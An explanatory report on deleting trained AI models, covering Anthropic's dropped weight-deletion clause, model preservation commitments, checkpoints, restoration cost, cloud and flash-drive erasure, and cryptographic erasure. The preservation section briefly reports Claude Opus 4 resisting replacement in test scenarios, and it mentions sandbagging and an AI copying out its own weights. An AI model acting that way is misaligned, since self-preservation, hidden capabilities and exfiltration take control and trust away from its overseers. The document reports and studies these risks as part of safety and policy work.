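# Whether a trained AI model can be completely deleted when checkpoints, backups and derived artifacts remain

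## What does it mean to delete a trained AI model completely?

A trained AI model is a set of files. The most important files hold its weights, which are the numbers produced by training. Together with the model's architecture (the fixed plan of calculations that uses those numbers), the weights determine what the model does. Destroying these files deletes the model in the simplest sense, but training and using a model also leaves other material behind, some of which contains enough information to restore the model or its abilities. A developer can therefore destroy every file labeled with the model's name and still have most of what made it dangerous, so a definition of complete deletion has to specify which materials must be destroyed.

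A large language model has billions of weights, sometimes trillions. Training adjusts them a little at a time over an enormous body of text, and this is the expensive part of making a model. To run, a model also needs its architecture and inference code (the software that runs the model). *Model weight preservation*, an essay on whether companies should keep their old models, uses its title as shorthand for keeping all three. In principle a developer could disable a model by losing any of them, but programmers can rewrite lost software, whereas nobody can recover lost weights from a description. Discussions of deletion therefore focus mostly on weights.

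During a long training run, the developer saves checkpoints, which are snapshots of the model's weights. A checkpoint often also includes the optimizer state, the running statistics that the training algorithm keeps for each weight and needs to resume training smoothly.

Two common techniques create a new model from an existing one. Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a smaller, more specific dataset, so the new weights start as a copy of the old ones. Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. The student can learn much of what the teacher can do, even though the two may have no weights in common.

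A derived artifact is anything that comes from a model and carries information about it. Student models and fine-tuned versions are derived artifacts, and so is text that the model wrote, which becomes synthetic data when somebody trains a model on it. Stored activations and stored logits are also derived artifacts. Activations are the intermediate numbers a model computes while it processes an input. Logits are the scores it gives to every possible next token, or word fragment, before it turns them into probabilities.

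### Anthropic's deletion clause

Since 2023, the developers of the most capable models have published policies on what they will do if a model turns out to be dangerous. One of these policies, version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), provided for deletion. Under this version, in force from May 2025, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, tested its models against capability thresholds. One threshold was the ability to significantly help people with an undergraduate science background make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model past that threshold needed protections called the ASL-3 standard (for AI Safety Level), including security strong enough to keep criminal groups and most other attackers from stealing the weights.

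Section 6.2 described what Anthropic would do if a model needed those protections and the company could not supply them at once. Anthropic would first try interim measures, such as moving the weights to an isolated network with no other purpose. If those could not reduce the risk enough, Anthropic wrote, "we will delete model weights". It expected to need this rarely.

Section 6.2 does not define deletion or mention checkpoints, backups or fine-tuned versions, but its purpose gives some guidance. Anthropic meant deletion to protect against the theft of weights it could not guard. A thief who broke in after the deletion could still take a checkpoint from the last week of training, which would be nearly as useful as the final weights, so deletion has to cover more than the final weights file to serve that purpose. Under a broader neighbouring commitment, Anthropic would not train any other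 model of comparable or greater capability until ASL-3 security was in place. It judged capability by "Effective Compute", which combines the amount of computation with improvements in algorithms. This rule suggests that the company should not hold the capability at all while it cannot protect it, which would require more than deleting one file.

Such loose wording is common. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve developers' policies against 65 criteria they adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. They found many commitments too vague for an outsider to tell whether the company had kept them, and a promise to "delete model weights" seems a fair example. The wording can also matter legally, because California's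 SB 53, as Stelling and colleagues note, provides for fines of up to $1 million each time a large developer violates its own published framework, though it remains unclear what counts as a violation.

The clause no longer appears in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective July 8, 2026 and the latest version found, which has no provision for deleting weights. It was evidently removed in the rewrite of February 24, 2026, since the section that held it is missing from the contents list of version 3.0 of the policy (2026). In its public history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) calls version 3.0 a comprehensive rewrite and does not mention deletion.

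Anthropic's general explanation for the rewrite is a collective action problem. Earlier versions committed the company to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. Anthropic came to think that if it stopped alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It now separates what it will do regardless of others from what it recommends to the whole industry. This is probably why it dropped the deletion clause, which would have applied only if the company failed to meet a required standard. Anthropic no longer binds itself to such standards in advance, so the clause would have had no trigger.

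The remaining commitment is that if Anthropic has a significant lead with a highly capable model, it will delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. In April 2026 Anthropic also made explicit that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks appropriate. Presumably it could also choose to delete a model, but it no longer promises to. There is no sign of a return to the older structure. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that on October 19, 2026, the company was still revising the public goals that version 3 introduced.

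Other developers seem never to have promised to delete weights. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the AI safety non-profit METR, collects passages from twelve developers' policies, including those on when they would halt deployment or development. Among the passages on halting, only Anthropic's, from version 2.2 of its policy, mention deleting weights. OpenAI committed to halting further development of a model at its "Critical" capability level until it had specified adequate safeguards. Microsoft would pause development and deployment, and the Emirati company G42 would pause further work on a model's capabilities if it could not reach the necessary level of security. None of these steps removes existing weights. METR worked with excerpts and stopped at December 2025, so it could have missed a clause elsewhere in a policy or in a 2026 revision.

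### The promise to keep the weights

While the deletion clause was still in force, Anthropic published *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (November 4, 2025). In it, the company promised to preserve the weights of all publicly released models, and of all models in significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. The announcement has no exception for a model that turns out to be dangerous. The two commitments could therefore have conflicted over a released model during the sixteen weeks before version 3.0 replaced the older policy, though as far as outsiders know they never did.

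Anthropic gave four reasons for preservation. First, some Claude models had misbehaved in tests when they faced replacement. In fictional scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued for its own continued existence, preferring ethical means but turning to "concerning misaligned behaviors" when it had no others. Such behaviour might become rarer if developers retire models in ways the models are less likely to find threatening. Second, users grow attached to particular models. Third, researchers can learn from comparing old models with new ones. Fourth, and most speculatively according to Anthropic, models might have preferences or experiences that matter morally. Anthropic described preservation as a small, inexpensive step that avoids irreversibly ruling out future options.

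The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *On model weight preservation*, thought most readers would find these reasons add up to a considerable case. He rejected the first, however, arguing that if people adopt a policy because they fear provoking an AI, they should never have built and deployed it. His main objection rests on the weakness of testing. A capable model may hide what it can do during testing (researchers call this sandbagging), and since GPT-4 in 2023 people have kept discovering new capabilities in models for months after release. If a released model proved extremely dangerous in biological weapons, cybersecurity or self-improvement, the developer would have to shut it down quickly. Häggström argued that keeping the weights after that may be unacceptably reckless, because an outsider could steal them, or the AI or a related system could copy them out. He concluded that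 Anthropic should break its promise in that situation and, since the situation is plausible, should not have made the promise at all.

*Model weight preservation* calls this concern "fairly compelling". One possible reply is that an ironclad promise would help a company make deals with an AI whose goals conflict with its own. The paper doubts that an absolute promise is credible and expects one with safety exceptions to be believed more readily. It also questions the welfare reason, because even if some being associated with a model matters morally, a stored file of weights may do no more for its survival than a stored DNA sample does for a dead person.

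An exception for dangerous models would conflict little with most of Anthropic's four reasons. It would conflict more with research, because a model with unexpected and dangerous abilities is the one safety researchers would most like to study. A commenter on Häggström's post suggested holding such a model for a time in an offline, high-security facility, with a fixed date for permanent deletion. Apart from the end date, this resembles the isolated network in Anthropic's 2025 policy. It only postpones the problem, because someone still has to delete the model on that date, and by then the researchers will have made new files from it.

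### Three standards of completeness

"We deleted the model" can mean at least three things, each more demanding than the last because each includes the one before.

1. *No copy*: no readable copy of the model's weights remains. An encrypted copy passes if every copy of its key is gone.
2. *No cheap rebuild*: in addition, nothing remains from which someone could rebuild an equivalent model for much less than the original training cost.
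3. *No capability*: in addition, no system that the developer holds has the capability that led to the deletion.

A developer might wipe the finished weights from every disk but forget a checkpoint from late in training. This meets the no-copy standard, because the checkpoint's numbers differ from the final ones, but fails the no-cheap-rebuild standard, because a short further training run would produce much the same model. Even after erasing the checkpoint and everything else derived from the model, the developer would fail the no-capability standard if its next model, trained separately, were just as good at designing pathogens.

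The middle standard needs a measure, and restoration cost supplies one. It is the compute or money that someone would need to recover an equally capable model from what remains, as a share of the cost of the original training:

restoration cost = (cost of the cheapest route back to an equally capable model) ÷ (cost of the original training)

Suppose a training run cost $200 million and the developer still holds a checkpoint from nine-tenths of the way through. Finishing the run would cost roughly another $20 million, so the restoration cost is 10 per cent. If an intact copy of the final weights also sits on a forgotten disk, the restoration cost is close to zero, and erasing the checkpoint does not change it. The restoration cost is the cost of the cheapest available route, so a developer can erase nearly everything and barely raise it. An early checkpoint and a large store of the model's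 answers may together offer a cheaper route than either alone. A developer that keeps its training data and code can always train again, which caps the restoration cost at about 100 per cent, the price of a new run.

"Equally capable" should refer to the capability that prompted the deletion. If a model was deleted because it could break into computer networks, a small student model that kept that skill should count as equally capable, even if it lost most of its teacher's general knowledge.

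The definition sets no threshold for "much less", and a share of the original cost can mislead on its own. One per cent of a $200 million training run is $2 million, which some criminal organisations could pay. The share is useful for comparing remnants, but to judge whether the remaining risk is tolerable, a developer also has to consider who might get hold of the remnant and what they could afford.

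The standards also require different kinds of evidence. To show that no copy remains, a developer needs to know where its files are. To show that the model can't easily be rebuilt, it needs the model's lineage, the record of which models and datasets came from which. Lineage can't show that the capability is gone, because an unrelated model may have it too. The developer has to test every system it holds, and those tests can fail to bring out an ability that a model has, which is the basis of Häggström's objection.

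A clause like Anthropic's, which was meant to leave thieves nothing worth taking, seems to require at least that what remains can't be used to rebuild the model cheaply. The no-capability standard is much stricter, because a developer could meet it only by giving up its other models of similar strength, and probably their successors.

### What other developers hold

All three standards cover only what the developer itself holds, not copies that others have already stolen or downloaded, or models that other companies build. Those companies may not be far behind. Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" that only a few months often separate the leading US companies, and that the gap between US and Chinese models is generally six to twelve months. Several Chinese developers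 publish their weights, and no developer can recall weights once they are public.

Amodei gave these figures to show that a six-week delay at his own company was substantial, and they describe models in general. The lag for a particular dangerous ability could be shorter or much longer. If the figures are roughly right, a company that completely deletes the world's most capable model keeps others from having its capability for between a few months and a year. During that time, thieves have one less target, and governments and other developers have a little longer to prepare.

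## Which copies of the weights do training and serving leave behind?

By the time a large model reaches its users, its developer may hold hundreds or thousands of copies of its weights. The training software saves the weights repeatedly so that a hardware failure doesn't ruin the run. Engineers then create more copies when they adapt the finished weights, compress them and load them onto the servers that run the model for users. A developer that wants to delete the model has to know where all of these copies are.

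### Why training runs save so often

Developers train large models on thousands of GPUs, which need one another's results at every step, so a single failure can stop the whole job. Meta recorded 466 interruptions over 54 days of training its largest model on about 16,000 GPUs, or one every 2.8 hours, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). It had planned 47 of them for maintenance such as firmware upgrades, and it attributed about 78 per cent of the 419 unexpected ones to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. Smaller jobs also fail often. *TrainMover* (2024) gives a mean time to failure of 7.9 hours for a job on 1,024 GPUs.

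After a failure, the job restarts from its latest checkpoint and repeats the work done since. If Meta had saved once an hour, it would have repeated half an hour of work on average after each unexpected failure, adding up to about 16 per cent of the 54 days. Saving every five minutes would have reduced that to a little over 1 per cent. Meta spent more than 90 per cent of the period on useful training, so it must have saved more often than hourly. The Chinese developer DeepSeek typically saved every five minutes on the cluster described in *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (2024).

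*Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes ByteRobust, a system that can save a checkpoint after every training step, meaning every update of the weights. In tests on up to 16,384 GPUs, this slowed training by less than 1 per cent. Older systems saved only every 30 minutes or every 100 steps, because writing to remote storage held up training. A job needs a recent checkpoint to restart after a hardware fault, and also after engineers interrupt it to change code or data, which ByteDance's engineers did 9,582 times in three months.

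### Where the training copies are

A full checkpoint holds everything a training job needs to resume. For a reinforcement-learning job on 512 GPUs, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the weights, the optimizer state, the learning-rate schedule, the state of the random number generators, a step counter and a pointer into the stored data. It recommends writing each checkpoint to a fast local drive, copying it to cloud storage in the background, and automatically deleting all but the last three.

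ByteRobust keeps its recovery copies closer to the GPUs. During training, each machine holds only a piece of the model, called a shard. The system saves each shard to that machine's main memory and solid-state drive, and sends a second copy to another machine that the same fault is unlikely to disable. The cluster therefore holds at least two complete copies of a recent state, split across many machines.

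Unlike main memory, a solid-state drive keeps its contents when the power goes off, so a machine removed from a job may still hold shards of the model unless someone wipes it. ByteRobust regularly removes machines. To save time, it may remove a group of eight when only one or two are faulty, then send them all for testing. A single shard can't run as a model, but a set of them might cover all the weights.

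The system in *TierCheck* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) writes full "base" checkpoints to remote storage and keeps only the changes since the last base in the memory of local and neighbouring machines. The changes are of little use without the base, so a developer most needs to erase the remote copy.

Some checkpoints are kept much longer than restarting a job requires. *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models* (2026) describes training on the Aurora supercomputer with dual checkpoints, so that the job always had a valid one to restart from. The engineers also kept a separate series of weights-only checkpoints so that they could return to a much earlier point if training went wrong. These took up an eighth of the space of full checkpoints, which makes it easier to keep many of them.

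Storage systems can also move old checkpoints to less visible locations. *A Survey of LLM × DATA* (2025) describes one system, ByteCheckpoint, that transfers checkpoints to slower hard disks after engineers have evaluated them and found nothing wrong with the training. Copies that nobody needs for recovery may therefore survive longest.

Commercial developers rarely say how many checkpoints they keep, but open projects give some idea. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, released a checkpoint for every 100 steps of their 80,957-step run, or about 810 in all. The model has only 1.6 billion weights, which fill about 3 GB, but the whole series with optimizer state takes up roughly 13,000 GB. The developers of OLMo 2, another open model, have also published checkpoints from before the end of training, and Donaghy and colleagues used one from its first stage as a comparison.

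### From the finished weights to the users

Developers sometimes build the final model from several checkpoints. In the last stage of Llama 3's pretraining, Meta reduced the learning rate to zero and averaged several checkpoints from that stage to produce the final pretrained model. Anyone who kept those checkpoints could recompute the average with very little computation, even if Meta erased the final model.

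Pretraining teaches a model to predict text. Post-training teaches it to follow instructions, use tools and answer in the way people prefer. Meta did its post-training in several rounds, using the best models from earlier rounds to collect data for later ones. It also trained a reward model, which scores answers, from the same pretrained checkpoint. A project like this leaves a family of full-size models that share most of their training history, including rejected candidates that never had a public name. Models that customers or other teams fine-tune later need separate treatment because they can lose some abilities while keeping others.

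Developers then often compress the model by quantization, which stores each weight less precisely. In 4-bit quantization, the software typically divides the weights into small groups, chooses a scale for each group and rounds every weight to the nearest of 16 levels on that scale. Nobody can recover the exact original weights from the rounded ones, so on a strict reading a quantized file might pass the no-copy standard. But if the compressed model was good enough to serve to users, it probably kept the capability that led to the deletion, and its restoration cost is close to zero. A more heavily compressed version may have lost that capability, but the developer would have to test it to find out.

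Serving a model creates more copies of its weights. *SpotServe* (2023) describes a system that runs language models on cheap cloud machines that the provider can take back at short notice. It splits each replica of the model across several GPUs, and if it loses every replica of one piece, it reloads the weights from a local disk or cloud storage. A serving machine may therefore have weights on its disk as well as in GPU memory. A company that serves a compressed model from 1,000 machines, each with a complete replica, has 1,000 copies in GPU memory and possibly another 1,000 on local disks. If it serves users on several continents, it probably also stores a master copy in each region so that new machines can load the weights from nearby.

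Researchers and safety evaluators inside the company also need copies, often of unreleased versions. They may store these on clusters that the serving team doesn't manage. Copies sent to outside evaluators or business partners are even harder to trace.

A crash dump from a training machine could contain a shard of the weights. When a program fails, the operating system can write the program's memory to disk so that engineers can look for the cause. An ordinary dump covers main memory, not the separate memory on the GPUs, but systems like ByteRobust keep recent checkpoints in main memory. These dumps are easy to overlook because their filenames may mention neither the model nor a checkpoint.

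### How much space the copies take

A hypothetical model with 1 trillion weights, stored at 16 bits (two bytes) each, takes up 2 terabytes (TB). Wan and colleagues put the state of Adam, a widely used optimizer, at six times the size of the weights, or 12 TB here. This state usually consists of a more precise 32-bit copy of each weight and two running averages, each taking four bytes per weight. A full checkpoint takes 14 TB, or 12 TB if the developer leaves out the 16-bit weights and regenerates them from the 32-bit copy. The figure depends on the training software. The eightfold ratio on Aurora, for example, would give 16 TB.

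| What the developer stores | Size for 1 trillion weights |
|---|---|
| 4-bit quantized weights | about 0.5 TB |
| 16-bit weights | about 2 TB |
| One full checkpoint | 12–14 TB |
| 200 weights-only checkpoints | about 400 TB |
| 200 full checkpoints | 2,400–2,800 TB |

A run that saved a checkpoint every five minutes for 145 days would produce about 42,000 checkpoints. Storing them all in full would take at least 500,000 TB, so the developer has to discard nearly all of them during the run. Whether discarding a file destroys its contents depends on the storage system. Running the model requires only the weights, which would fit on a single consumer hard drive at either precision.

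### What an old checkpoint is worth

Suppose this model took 5 × 10²⁶ floating-point operations (FLOP, single arithmetic calculations) to train, on a cluster that sustains 4 × 10¹⁹ per second. That is the output of about 100,000 GPUs that can each reach 10¹⁵ per second at best and average 40 per cent of it. Meta reported 38 to 43 per cent for Llama 3. The full run takes

5 × 10²⁶ ÷ 4 × 10¹⁹ = 1.25 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 145 days.

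A checkpoint from 80 per cent of the way through leaves 1 × 10²⁶ FLOP to do, which takes the same cluster about 29 days. The restoration cost is 20 per cent. In general, it is the share of the run that comes after the checkpoint:

| Latest surviving checkpoint | Time to finish | Restoration cost |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of the run | 72 days | 50% |
| 80% | 29 days | 20% |
| 95% | 7 days | 5% |
| 99.5% | 17 hours | 0.5% |

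If the developer had kept 200 checkpoints at equal intervals, they would be about 17 hours of training apart. To ensure that restoring the model meant repeating half the training run, the developer would have to erase the final weights and all the checkpoints from the second half.

The time to finish also depends on who has the checkpoint. A rival developer with a similar cluster could complete the last fifth of training in a month, while a group with 1,000 of the same GPUs would need about eight years. Erasing the later checkpoints therefore gives real protection against a small group of thieves even if an 80 per cent checkpoint survives, but only if they need to finish the training.

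An unfinished model may already have the capability that led to the deletion. Donaghy and colleagues tracked OPEN-1B's loss on text kept out of its training data; a lower loss means the model predicts the text better. The loss fell from 6.59 early in training to 2.63 halfway through, 2.60 after three-quarters of the run and 2.58 at the end. By this measure, the last quarter of the compute improved the model very little.

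This is weak evidence about dangerous capabilities, because OPEN-1B is small, its mix of training data stayed the same throughout, and a particular skill could change a lot while average loss changes little. Still, it suggests that a developer shouldn't dismiss a checkpoint merely because it was saved long before training ended. The developer would have to test it for the capability in question.

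### Abilities added late in training

Developers often save specialized data for late in the run, so an old checkpoint can also lack more of the final model's abilities than its share of the compute would suggest. Wan and colleagues describe a typical pretraining run in five stages. After a warm-up and a long general stage, developers give more weight to data for particular abilities, such as mathematics, science, programming or understanding images. They then extend the amount of text the model can handle at once, for example from 8,000 to 256,000 tokens. Some finish by training on selected specialist or synthetic data.

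Meta also added mathematical data while training Llama 3 to improve its reasoning. Near the end of training, it extended the model's context window from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens in six increments, using about 800 billion training tokens. A checkpoint saved before this extension might contain extensive knowledge of software but be unable to process a large program in one go. That limitation could make the checkpoint less dangerous if the developer had deleted the final model because it could break into complex systems.

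The 29-day figure leaves out post-training. If post-training took another 1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, training the complete model would take 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Starting from the 80 per cent pretraining checkpoint, the cluster would need 58 days to finish pretraining and repeat post-training, using 33 per cent of the complete model's training compute. Starting from the final pretrained weights would still require 17 per cent, although someone who needed only part of what post-training provides could stop sooner.

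### Resuming with something missing

A stolen or archived checkpoint may contain only the weights, but it is nearly as useful as a full checkpoint several times its size. Losing the optimizer state should matter little, because Adam's running averages depend mainly on recent steps. With the settings that Donaghy and colleagues used, older information fades by 10 per cent per step in one average and 5 per cent in the other, so 100 steps after a restart, less than 1 per cent of either average comes from before it. Someone with only the weights could start the averages from zero, raise the learning rate gradually and rebuild the averages in a tiny fraction of a run with tens of thousands of steps. The resulting weights would differ from the originals, but the model should be about as capable. Fine-tuning commonly begins in the same way, with existing weights and a fresh optimizer.

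The order of the training data probably matters little to capability too. Donaghy and colleagues explain that in ordinary training software the order changes with the number of GPUs, so even a developer with all its data may not reproduce the original sequence on a different cluster. Without a record of how far training had got through the data, the developer wouldn't know which documents the model had already seen. It could reshuffle everything and accept some repetition, or use new text. Losing the data would be more serious, because the developer would have to collect and filter a replacement before continuing.

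Replacing the post-training recipe takes more than computing power. Meta's recipe included human judgments of pairs of answers, a reward model trained on them, selected examples for skills such as coding and tool use, and settings for each round. A thief with a pretrained checkpoint would need substitutes for all of these, although papers like Meta's describe much of the method. The original developer probably uses a version of the same recipe for its next model, so it would still have the recipe after deleting this model.

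### Rebuilding identical weights

Resuming training from a checkpoint normally produces a similar model rather than the same one, even with the original data and code, because computers round numbers and the order of addition affects the result. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds the result to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which rounds to 101. GPUs add long lists of numbers in parallel, and different hardware groups them differently. The resulting small differences carry forward through thousands of updates.

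Rerunning training can produce exactly the same weights if software fixes the order of every operation and records every choice. In *Unlearning at Scale*, Abdullah X (2025) tested this as a way to remove chosen examples from a model's training. For each small batch of data, his system writes a 32-byte record that includes the random seed, learning rate and step number, and it keeps a separate list of the examples used. As a check, he replayed training from a saved checkpoint of the open model Pythia 2.8B with nothing removed, and the result matched the original run in all 2,775,208,960 weights and in the optimizer state.

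The log and the list of examples took up about 4 megabytes, or 0.04 per cent of the starting checkpoint's size. But the replay took 3,192 seconds, compared with 3,183 for the original run, so the log saved no computation. The experiments were short continuations of existing models on a single GPU, with fixed software and logging from the start, so they don't show that anyone could replay a large run from logs kept for other purposes.

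Donaghy and colleagues went further by making a complete pretraining run on 48 GPUs reproducible. They fixed the order of the arithmetic, the data and the communication between machines, and derived all the randomness from a single seed. Anyone can rerun any step on a different kind of processor and check that the result matches bit for bit. This made training about five times slower than an optimized conventional version on the same number of GPUs.

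Other results suggest that exact replay can add much less overhead if it uses the same kind of hardware. *ReplayAudit* (2026) reproduced all 2,100 fine-tuning steps it tested on models of 7 to 14 billion weights, with training 9 to 11 per cent slower in those runs. DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that it built deterministic software for its own large models with minimal loss of speed, mainly to help find faults and keep training stable. Wan and colleagues report that ByteDance's engineers sometimes rerun a few steps after changing their code and check that the loss matches the earlier run exactly.

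*Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) concludes that exact reproduction of large models is a tractable engineering problem, though much of its evidence concerns running models rather than training them. Thinking Machines Lab obtained identical outputs from an 8-billion-weight model in 1,000 repeated runs, with a throughput overhead of 61.5 per cent. Another team later reduced the overhead to about 34 per cent and helped make reinforcement-learning training fully reproducible. Nobody appears to have replayed a complete frontier training run, but exact replay from a late checkpoint looks plausible for a developer that prepared for it.

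A training log that allows exact replay barely lowers the compute needed to restore a deleted model, because an ordinary resumed run should recover an equally capable one with about the same compute. The log would matter more if a dangerous ability had appeared partly by chance, since an exact replay would reproduce it and a fresh run might not.

A log also makes it harder to permanently destroy a particular set of weights. If the replay has to start from a saved checkpoint, erasing every suitable checkpoint makes the log useless. A fully reproducible run like OPEN-1B can be replayed without a saved checkpoint, because its software generates the starting weights from the seed. As long as the seed, data and code survive, someone can rebuild the deleted weights exactly by repeating the full training run.

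## Does deleting files from cloud storage and backups destroy the weights?

Deleting a file from cloud storage usually destroys it eventually, but this can take about six months and doesn't affect the developer's separate backups or copies on local drives. If the developer encrypted every copy of a model under a key that it controls, it can make them all unreadable more quickly by destroying the key. Whether this works depends mostly on how the developer set up its storage before training began.

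### What happens after a delete command

A cloud store typically splits a large file into pieces and keeps several copies of each piece on different machines, sometimes in different regions. An index records where the pieces are. A delete command first changes the index, so the file disappears from listings and ordinary requests for it fail, but the pieces are still on the drives.

According to Google Cloud (2024), its systems first mark the data for deletion, and some services then allow a recovery period in case the customer made a mistake. Software then reclaims the space on the active systems, and other data gradually overwrites the old contents. Backups take longest because Google copies whole systems in daily, weekly and monthly cycles and waits for each backup to expire instead of removing individual files from it.

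| Stage | Google's stated time |
|---|---|
| Marking the data for deletion | within 24 hours, as a goal |
| Internal recovery period, where one applies | up to 30 days |
| Removal from active systems | generally about two months after the request |
| Expiry from backups | within six months of the request |

Google commits to finishing within about 180 days. Its document dates from May 2024, so the details may have changed since.

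Customers can also have their own recovery windows. According to Google Cloud's *Introducing Cloud Storage soft delete*, in March 2024 the company turned on a feature that lets customers restore deleted files for seven days by default. Customers can adjust this period for each bucket (a named container for files). Microsoft's Azure has long let customers choose a similar window of one day to one year. A cautious developer would add its own window to the provider's 180 days.

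Old versions can last much longer. Many storage services can keep a file's previous contents whenever someone replaces or deletes it. When this setting is on, an ordinary delete command only hides the latest version, and the earlier ones remain until someone deletes each of them or an automatic rule does. Suppose a training job saves a 14 TB checkpoint once a day for 145 days, always under the name "latest". The engineers would see one file, but the storage service would hold 145 checkpoints, or about 2,000 TB.

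During the customer's recovery window, a thief with an administrator's password may be able to restore the files with a single command. After that, the remaining data can't be reached through the customer's account, and a thief would need access to the provider's internal systems. Most of the risk from ordinary intruders is therefore in the first few days, while a government or a corrupt employee of the provider could remain a threat for the full six months.

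### Backups that nobody can delete

Google's 180-day period covers the backups Google makes of its own systems. If the developer copied its checkpoints to a second bucket, another provider or a tape archive, deleting the originals does not delete those copies. The developer has to delete each one separately, and each has its own waiting periods.

Some copies also carry a retention lock, a setting that stops users from deleting or changing a file before a fixed date. Companies use these locks to keep records that regulators require and to protect backups from criminals who try to destroy them before demanding a ransom. The strictest locks apply to administrators too, since a criminal may have an administrator's password. Amazon's S3 storage service offers a lock that even the account's owner can't shorten, so the only way to delete the file early is to close the whole account.

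A developer that locks its weekly backups for a year can therefore decide to delete a model in January and still have a copy in December. A court order to preserve evidence can have the same effect without a technical lock. In both cases the encrypted file has to stay, although the developer may still control the key to a technically locked copy.

### Why overwriting fails on flash drives

Developers also keep weights on drives in their own machines, and could try to overwrite them with zeros or random numbers. This works well on magnetic hard disks, because new data normally goes to the same physical place as the old. Solid-state drives, which store data in flash memory, normally write new data to a different place.

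Flash memory consists of small pages grouped into blocks. *Reliably Erasing Data From Flash-Based Solid State Drives* (Wei, Grupp and colleagues, 2011) describes chips with 64 to 256 pages per block. The drive can write to a single page but can erase only a whole block. When a computer replaces part of a file, the drive therefore writes the new data to an empty page, updates an internal map and leaves the old page until it next erases that block. The computer then reads only the new version. The drives tested in the paper also had 6 to 25 per cent more physical memory than advertised, and ordinary commands can't directly address the extra space.

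Wei and colleagues tested what erasing leaves behind by filling drives with a recognisable pattern, trying to erase it, then taking the drives apart and reading the flash chips directly. Their reading device cost $1,000 to build, and they estimated that a simpler one would cost $200. In one test they saved 1,000 small files on a drive and found up to 16 stale copies of some of them.

Overwriting single files never worked reliably in tests of 13 methods from government standards and commercial software. On the solid-state drives tested, each method left between 4 and 75 per cent of a 1 GB file in its worst run. Overwriting all the free space on a drive 100 times left 79 to 87 per cent of the deleted data. Overwriting an entire drive twice usually worked, but one drive still had about 1 per cent of its data after 20 passes.

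Built-in erase commands worked better when manufacturers had implemented them correctly. Eight of the 12 drives reported support for such a command. One of the eight encrypted its contents, so the researchers couldn't check the result. The command worked reliably on four of the other seven. On one of the remaining three, it returned a success message but left all the data intact.

Four per cent of a weights file is of little use by itself, but a model in service may sit on many drives. Suppose a developer overwrites the same file on 100 machines, and a random 4 per cent survives on each. The chance that a given piece is missing from every drive is

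0.96¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.017

so someone who collected all 100 drives could recover about 98 per cent of the file. The real remnants wouldn't be perfectly random, and few thieves could get 100 drives out of a data centre. Still, a developer shouldn't treat each drive's remnants as harmless because they are small.

These drives are now more than 15 years old, so their failure rates are weak evidence about current products. But overwriting single files failed because flash memory can't replace data in place, and that is still true.

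### Clear, purge and destroy

The usual reference on wiping storage is NIST's *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (2025), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The current version, Revision 2, came out on September 26, 2025, and replaced one from 2014. In the public draft of July 2025, Chandramouli and Hibbard (2025) defined three methods by how hard it should be to recover the data afterwards:

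- *Clear* protects against someone using the drive's normal commands. It usually means overwriting every location that those commands can reach.
- *Purge* makes recovery infeasible even with the best laboratory techniques, but may leave the drive usable. Examples are special erase commands that reach a drive's hidden areas, and cryptographic erasure.
- *Destroy* gives the same protection against laboratory recovery and leaves the drive unable to store data.

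Clearing a flash drive isn't enough for weights that a developer considers too dangerous to keep. Chandramouli and Hibbard warned that users who overwrite flash drives as they would magnetic disks may expose their data, because flash drives have spare cells and spread writes around, which puts some of the data out of reach. Connolly writes in *NIST 800-88 Rev.2* that the final text recommends purging instead of clearing whenever possible, and destroying drives with highly sensitive data before they leave the organisation.

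The draft advised against shredding or pulverising drives for anything but the least sensitive data, because modern drives store data so densely that fragments may still be readable. Google's document, which follows NIST's 2014 guidelines, describes overwriting retired hard drives with zeros, checking them, and crushing or shredding those it can't erase. Because Google also encrypts stored customer data, a fragment should be unreadable without the key.

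Cloud customers can't shred the provider's drives or send them special erase commands. They don't know which drives hold their files, and other customers' data may be on the same ones. The draft concluded that cryptographic erasure "may be the only viable option" for purging cloud storage. SNIA, a storage industry association, has listed a more detailed standard for wiping cloud and virtual storage, IEEE 2883.2, as still in development.

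### Destroying the key instead of the data

Cryptographic erasure destroys the key to encrypted data, commonly 32 bytes (256 bits) long, because well-encrypted data is useless without it. If one key encrypts 200 full checkpoints of a model with 1 trillion weights, along with their backups, a developer could erase them all by destroying every copy of that key instead of overwriting up to 2,800 TB of data plus every backup.

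Large storage systems usually have two layers of keys. A *data key* encrypts the file, and a *wrapping key* encrypts the data key. The system stores the encrypted data key next to the file and keeps the wrapping key somewhere safer, often in a hardware security module. This is a tamper-resistant device that uses keys internally and is designed not to release them. Loading a model then takes four steps:

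1. A server reads the encrypted weights and the encrypted data key from storage.
2. It sends the encrypted data key to the security module.
3. The module checks that the server has permission, decrypts the data key and returns it.
4. The server uses the data key to decrypt the weights into memory.

BitRaser, which sells erasure software, points out that the owner can replace the wrapping key without decrypting and re-encrypting all the data. The owner only has to re-encrypt the small data keys.

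The same arrangement lets a developer make every encrypted backup unreadable at once by destroying the wrapping key. A backup of the bucket contains the encrypted weights and the encrypted data key, but not the wrapping key, so once that key is gone, no security module can perform step 3 for any copy. This includes replicas, old versions, backups under a retention lock and backups the developer has forgotten. Google uses cryptographic erasure in Cloud Storage partly because it can make a customer's data unreadable before the backups expire.

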